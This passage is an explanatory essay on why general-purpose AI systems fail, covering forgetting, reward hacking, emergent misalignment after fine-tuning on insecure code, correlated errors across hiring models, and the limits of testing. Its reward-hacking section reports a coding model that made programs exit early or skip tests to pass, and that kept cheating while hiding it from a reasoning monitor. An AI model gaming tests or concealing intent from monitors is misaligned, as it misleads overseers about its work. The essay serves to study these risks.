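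Both methods can fail. An agent that can't read yet doesn't improve on a page of text, so it can't tell the page from static, even though the page would be worth returning to later. Several models can also agree because they all learned the same shortcut, which leaves the agent no incentive to visit the places where the shortcut would fail.

### Forgetting earlier skills

An agent's data also changes as it moves from one activity to the next. If a robot spends one month in a kitchen and the next in a garden, the second month's data contains no kitchen examples. The average loss on that data does not depend on how well the robot handles a kitchen, so training can destroy that skill without raising the loss.

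This can happen even when a model has enough capacity for both skills. Suppose a robot should grip a glass with a force of 2 and a jar with a force of 6. It calculates the force as *a* + *b* × (1 for a jar, 0 for a glass), with *a* and *b* both starting at zero. The right solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = 4.

1. The robot practises only with glasses. This adjusts *a* to 2 and leaves *b* at 0.
2. It then practises only with jars. The force is 4 too low, and gradient training corrects *a* and *b* equally, so *a* becomes 4 and *b* becomes 2.
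3. The robot now grips jars correctly, but it grips glasses with a force of 4, twice what it should be.

If it alternated between glasses and jars, the error on glasses, measured after each session with jars, would fall from 2 to 1, then to 0.5, and so on. Replay, in which the developer stores some old examples and mixes them into later training, has a similar effect. Keeping the original text limits model collapse in much the same way. The developer can also penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks.

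Replay protects outdated knowledge along with useful skills. If a model continues to train on old articles that name Paris Saint-Germain as Messi's club, it will be slower to learn that he has moved. A general-purpose system also has so many skills that developers cannot test all of them after every update, so a rarely used one may disappear unnoticed.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is similar to relying on a shortcut, but the agent can find the shortcut by itself. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests. It passes 60% of the time if it tries to solve the problems properly, and every time if it makes the program end early in a way that the testing software counts as a pass. The best policy for this reward is therefore to cheat, just as the best predictor in the X-ray example follows the scanner's mark.

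Learning by trial and error makes even a rare loophole dangerous. If an agent stumbles on the loophole in one attempt in 1,000, a training run of 100,000 attempts will include about 100 such cases, and each reward makes the agent more likely to exploit the loophole again. By contrast, a cue that appears in one of every 1,000 examples in a fixed dataset stays that rare throughout training.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported this behaviour in a reasoning model they were training on programming tasks. The model learned to make programs exit before all the tests had run, and to raise a signal that made the testing software skip a test. It often wrote its plan in its reasoning, so a second model that read the reasoning caught more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers strongly penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating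 but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

This study is good evidence that a reward can teach a general-purpose model to cheat, and that penalising the visible signs can hide the problem. It doesn't show how common cheating is in finished products, since the researchers could fix these loopholes once they knew about them.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Homes are a test of whether learning from actions carries over to new places, because every kitchen has different handles, lighting and clutter, and a developer can't collect data in all of them. In 2024, New York University and its partners released Robot Utility Models, a system that learned five short tasks from human demonstrations, including opening drawers and picking up paper bags. It succeeded 90% of the time on average in places and with objects that were not in its training data. About three-quarters of attempts succeeded on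 the first try, and the success rate rose to 90% when a separate AI model checked the result and had the robot try again.

A robot that completes each short task 90% of the time is still too unreliable for housework. If tidying a kitchen takes ten such tasks and failures are independent, the robot completes all of them only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 on longer jobs, such as cleaning a kitchen or a bedroom, in homes absent from its training data. It could do many of these jobs, but not reliably.

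The model had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 places, along with far more data from other robots and the web. Its performance improved as the training data covered more places. With about 100, it came close to a version that had also trained in the test homes. Like the experiments with CLIP, this suggests that varied data can make a system robust to new conditions of a familiar kind, such as a home with the usual cupboards in a new arrangement. That robustness might not extend to a home with no cupboards or one where a toddler moves things.

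### Can tools make up for what training lacks?

An agent can look up information it doesn't have. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that there are some inputs no model can handle without outside help. Adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply yesterday's news or the contents of a private document if that information is in neither the training data nor the input. They also include tasks that need exact calculation, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, which language models do unreliably but a calculator does perfectly.

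Wang and colleagues count a system with a search engine as an agent only if it also recognises when an input is unfamiliar and in what way, chooses a suitable response, and checks the result, starting again if the check fails. For a question about a new drug in an unusual group of patients, such a system might search for the drug and the patient group separately, and ask a doctor if the sources disagree.

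The argument about missing information is hard to dispute. Wang and colleagues describe their formal result, that adding tools can only extend what a system can handle, as true by design. The argument about calculation is weaker because it rests mainly on failures observed in existing models. Wang and colleagues say only that theoretical results suggest the cause goes beyond current training. They report no experiments of their own, and say that many of the systems they cite as evidence have only some of the features they require.

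They also concede that agents fail in new ways. A search can return the wrong document, and errors can compound over many steps, as with the robot in the kitchen. They reply that a person can inspect a retrieved document or a calculator's output but has nothing similar to inspect when a model answers from memory, though this helps only if someone does the checking. Search results may also include the AI-written pages that Pew and Dolezal and colleagues counted, so two sources that agree may be repeating the same model's error.

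The hardest requirement is probably recognising an unfamiliar input. In the X-ray example, the model's average confidence was still about 91% after its accuracy had fallen to 50%. An agent that searched or asked for help only when its confidence was low would rarely have done so, although a doctor was available. Searching on every question would avoid this, but it would take more time and expose the system to more bad documents. A web search also would not help with a change that affects the evidence itself, such as the scanner's mark. The hospital would have to compare some of the model's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients.

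## Why generality might make these problems worse

Narrow systems also learn from noisy data, follow shortcuts and fail when conditions change, as the X-ray model did once the hospital used portable scanners for everyone. Generality might make these problems worse for four reasons. A general-purpose system has no fixed task by which its developers could judge which data is noise, and no fixed range of uses that a test could cover. It uses the same internal representations for many subjects, so a fault learned in one can appear in another. And many people rely on the same few models, or on models trained on similar data, so the same errors affect many of them at once.

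### Which data is noise?

The developers of a narrow model that recommends treatments for stomach ulcers can discard a medical handbook from 1950 because it prescribes milk and bland food. Doctors now know that bacteria cause many ulcers, and they treat those with antibiotics. But the same handbook is excellent evidence for a historian who asks how doctors used to treat ulcers.

Suppose that training on such handbooks raises a general model's accuracy by 20 points on historical questions about medicine and lowers it by 1 point on questions about current treatment. If a share *h* of the questions is historical, the average change is

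20*h* − (1 − *h*)

This is positive when *h* is above 1/21, or about 5%. The developers of the narrow model know that *h* is zero, but those of a general model have to guess it and also decide whether an error about a patient's treatment matters more than an error about history.

However, a large model may not have to choose. It can learn both what doctors recommended in 1950 and what they recommend now, and use whichever fits the question. The 1-point loss then disappears, and keeping the handbook does no harm for any value of *h*. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models tolerate junk text that hurts small ones, which supports this reply.

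The reply works only if the model can tell from the training text what kind of source it is, and from the user's question what kind of answer is wanted. A paragraph copied from the handbook may be missing its date. A patient who asks what helps against an ulcer won't add that the advice should be current, so post-training has to make current advice the default, and someone has to choose such a default for every subject on which sources conflict. However, some data is noise for practically any purpose, such as pages that a crawler decoded wrongly. The premise that nobody can say which data is noise is therefore an exaggeration, though it is true of outdated, informal, fictional and prejudiced text.

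### What can a test certify?

Suppose a hospital tests a narrow X-ray model on 3,000 randomly chosen images and finds no errors. If the model's true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1% for patients and scanners like those in the test.

A developer could check 3,000 random conversations with a general assistant. That would help estimate the average error rate but reveal little about rare uses. A task that comes up in one conversation in 100,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in the sample, so the assistant could fail at it every time and still pass the check. Giving each of 10,000 tasks its own test of 3,000 examples would take 30 million examples. People also invent new uses after the test, which no sample of past conversations would include.

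Narrow systems are no safer outside their range, and they often fail sooner. An X-ray classifier given a picture of a hand will still output a probability of lung disease. CLIP, which was trained on varied web data, lost about half as much accuracy on newly collected photographs as models trained only on ImageNet. For any particular unexpected input, a general system may well be the better choice.

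But the owner of a narrow system can restrict it to the kinds of input it was tested on, for example with software that rejects images from scanners that were not in the test. Nobody can do this for an assistant meant to answer whatever people ask, but a company can when it uses a general model for one job. A clinic that uses such a model only to sort appointment requests can test it on appointment requests. Whether a model has a fixed range of inputs therefore depends as much on how people use it as on the model itself.

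### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which a fault in one subject spread to many others. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

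How often it happened depended on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and a fairer figure of 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, compared with 20% for GPT-4o.

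Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, Betley and colleagues kept the same requests but used secure code as the answers. In the other, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a course on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so neither further training alone nor insecure code alone explains the effect. It seemed to depend on the answers implying an intention to harm the user.

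Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, and looked for features that became more active after the harmful training. In ordinary web text, the most influential of these responded mostly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

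Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Training on bad answers then strengthens a character who would give them, because this lowers the loss, and that character behaves badly on every subject. This is a case of underspecification, since the rules "write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the 6,000 examples and nothing in them favours the narrower rule.

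Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a similar explanation on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. He compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a speaker as reckless with its activity on prompts that described the same speaker as careful. Before any harmful training, part of the difference was the same across four unrelated topics. When he removed this shared part throughout the harmful training, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect.

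This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the fault from forming rather than from spreading. The role of intention also didn't show up in the model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of them were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. Nadaf did find a result that bears on generality. When he spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, it caused more broad misalignment than his control comparisons could explain.

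### How common is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, behaved clearly worse after training on insecure code with both seeds. The models usually learned the programming task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early preserved at least 90% of the new skill and avoided any measurable misalignment.

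Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 training sets, most of them not about code. They asked 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate after it, their measure is

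(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

A rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5 because it is half of the possible increase. The models' average scores across behaviours and training sets ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed.

The results for the most and least affected models call for caution. The most affected model, Ministral 3 14B, also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The training method adjusted a smaller part of the network in the least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, than in the others. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, but their largest model has 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein report for insecure code.

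Their results are also good evidence that a short test can't certify a general system. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions, but it raised the measure of discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on those eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour.

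These findings come from post-training on concentrated bad examples, whereas errors on the web are scattered. When Wang and colleagues diluted the bad answers with good ones, broad misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories of villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers the team generated from the same content did. A messy web page is therefore much less likely to cause this kind of damage than a set of bad example answers.

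### Do corrections spread too?

If shared representations carry faults from one subject to another, they should carry corrections as well. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned, using fewer than 200 good examples. After training on secure code, 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were still misaligned, compared with 0.5% after training on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault. If separate narrow systems had the same fault, their developer would have to repair each one.

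The repair was less complete than these rates suggest. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a correction can fail in contexts that resemble the harmful training. After training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, their GPT-4o model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When told to answer in the form of program text, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often.

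That remainder is small, but mixing the good and bad examples left much more misalignment. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt resembled a programming task. The educational control was also less harmless than Betley and colleagues had thought. When a question came with a similar educational purpose, 7.1% of answers from GPT-4.1 models trained on the control data were misaligned, compared with 0.3% from GPT-4o models.

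As with backdoors, clean data corrects a model's behavior only in the contexts the data includes. What a model learns in one context also doesn't always carry over to others. The models that Gaber and colleagues trained could hardly use in one language what they had read in another. A developer can't assume that a fault will stay where it arose, or that a correction will reach everywhere the fault has spread.

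### Ten employers and one applicant

Suppose ten employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and one qualified person applies to all ten. If the tools' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If the employers all use the same tool, the chance is 10%. The table adds a case in which the tools give the same result for a fifth of applicants and independent results for the rest.

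| Errors of the ten tools | Suited applicants whom all ten reject | Average wrongful rejections per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| Shared for a fifth of applicants | 2% | 1 |
| Identical | 10% | 1 |

The number of errors is the same in every row. When errors coincide, a few people bear all of them, and applying to another employer no longer helps. An audit of any single employer would find the same 10% error rate in every case.

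Real models fall between the extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the two picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on a harder test, mostly with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models also agreed more often, even when different companies had built them.

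Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rank real résumés for real job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used the models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the share wrongly excluded may be lower than 20%.

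Applicants as a group can gain when firms' decisions coincide. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each of which could hire one person, so the number of jobs was fixed. When all firms used one model, the same people got most of the offers and could pick the job they liked best, so those who were hired got jobs they preferred more. People who could send few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one raised the chance of a job about sevenfold when firms ranked at random, but only about twofold when all used the same model. The firms did worse, because the applicants whom human raters had judged best were less likely to be hired. Coinciding errors therefore harm the people whom the shared model misjudges, but not necessarily the average applicant.

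### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Two models can fail together because they have the same flaw or because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of questions. Now suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each hard question right. Each still scores 75%, but they are now both right or both wrong on 75% of questions, even though neither has influenced the other and they share no particular flaw.

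Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the test results that Kim and colleagues had used. (Monoculture is the usual name for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar models.) They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option, then measured only the agreement that ability and difficulty didn't explain. Most of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

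But the difficulty of a question is itself estimated from the models' errors, so if all the models have learned the same falsehood, the question about it looks hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which showed almost no excess agreement. As they added models from other companies, the agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement. They concluded that we can't tell from the data whether the models share flaws or the questions are hard, at least without a more varied set of models.

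The distinction may not matter to the applicant. Suppose that one suited applicant in ten has an unusual career, and that each of the ten tools wrongly rejects 70% of these applicants and 3.3% of the others, which again averages 10%. Even if the tools err independently within each group, all ten reject 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the applicants with unusual careers. Overall, that is about one suited applicant in 350, compared with one in 10 billion if every applicant were equally hard to judge. Jo and colleagues' method would not identify this as monoculture. The distinction does matter for the remedy, because a tool trained on different data would help if the tools learned too little about unusual careers from similar data, but not if the résumés lack the necessary information.

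Forecasts raise the same difficulty. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 past events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If three forecasts have equally large errors with correlation *r*, the error of their average has (1 + 2*r*)/3 times the variance of a single forecast's error. This is 33% for independent errors and 85% for *r* = 0.77, so averaging all three models is little better than using one. But some of this correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will make the same error on every toss, even though neither forecast is flawed.

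Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. Metaculus users' forecasts moved towards the models' estimates, but no significant effect remained after he accounted for their general movement towards the truth. This is weak evidence against such an influence, because he calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users also forecast much better than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

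### Can different models come from the same data?

If ten employers must train their tools on the same dataset, they could still try to make the tools fail on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this is possible. Some failures come from random choices during training. If half of all training runs on the same data produce a tool that misjudges a certain applicant, the probability that ten independent runs all do so is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. It proves that, for learning methods with a particular kind of stability, the chance of a joint failure shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

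Other failures come from the data, and repeating the training does not help with those. Suppose that one in 1,000 suitable applicants has a foreign qualification, and that the shared dataset has 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the dataset contains no such person, and all ten tools may then reject everyone with that qualification. If each employer had its own 1,000 examples, the chance that all ten sets lacked such a person would be about one in 22,000. The chance would be the same for a single shared set of 10,000 examples.

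Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, protecting against joint failures requires more data. The amount required grows with the logarithm of the protection, so reducing joint failures to one in a million can take about twice as much data as reducing them to one in 1,000. The theory covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes the data comes from the same population as the people the tools will judge. If web text systematically underrepresents a group, collecting more of it will not provide this protection.

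None of this requires a general-purpose system, since ten employers that buy the same narrow screening tool will make the same errors. But a general-purpose model can spread those errors beyond hiring, because a bank, a landlord and a court may use it too. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, for example, disadvantaged speakers of one dialect both when matching people with jobs and when judging defendants.

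### One mole, two systems

Suppose someone photographs a dark mole and wants to know whether it could be cancer. They could use a narrow classifier trained only on clinic photographs of skin labeled with biopsy results, or a general assistant that accepts images.

The classifier's developers know that the lighting and any ruler next to the mole are irrelevant to the diagnosis, and can check whether either changes the result. They can also report what share of cancers it finds in photographs from such clinics. But the classifier will also give a probability for a blurred phone picture or a coffee stain. The assistant has learned about far more than skin, so it may recognise the stain, ask for a sharper picture, or ask whether the mole has grown.

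The same breadth makes the assistant harder to test. Its answer may change if the user adds that a friend thought the mole looked harmless, or asks in another language. Checking 20 wordings in ten languages would require 200 tests per photograph, even without varying the earlier conversation. Further training to make the assistant friendlier might also make it more reassuring about moles, whereas the classifier stays the same until someone retrains it.

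Using both systems provides a second opinion only if they miss cancers in different people. If each independently misses 10% of cancers, 1% of cancers are missed by both. If both were trained on too few photographs of dark skin, they may miss the same cancers in people with dark skin, and the share missed by both would be closer to 10%. Which system finds more cancers depends on the two models and the photographs people actually take, so breadth alone can't determine it.

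### How much of the argument holds

The premise about testing is the strongest. No test can cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, and in the experiments on emergent misalignment, some models passed a standard set of questions but misbehaved on others. The premise is much weaker when a company restricts a general model to one job and tests it on that job.

Errors coincide more often than they would under random guessing, but it is unclear how much of this comes from shared training data. The harm also depends more on how many institutions use the same model than on how general the model is.

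Experiments show that a fault can spread from one subject to others in some models after post-training on concentrated harmful data. The effect ranges from almost nothing to very large, and stopping training early often prevents it. There is little evidence that ordinary errors in web data cause it. Corrections also spread between subjects, but less reliably to contexts that resemble the original fault.

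The premise about noise is the weakest as stated, because a large model can often learn from conflicting sources without confusing them. It does hold when neither the source nor the question shows which answer the user wants. Developers then have to choose a default for people whose purposes they don't know.
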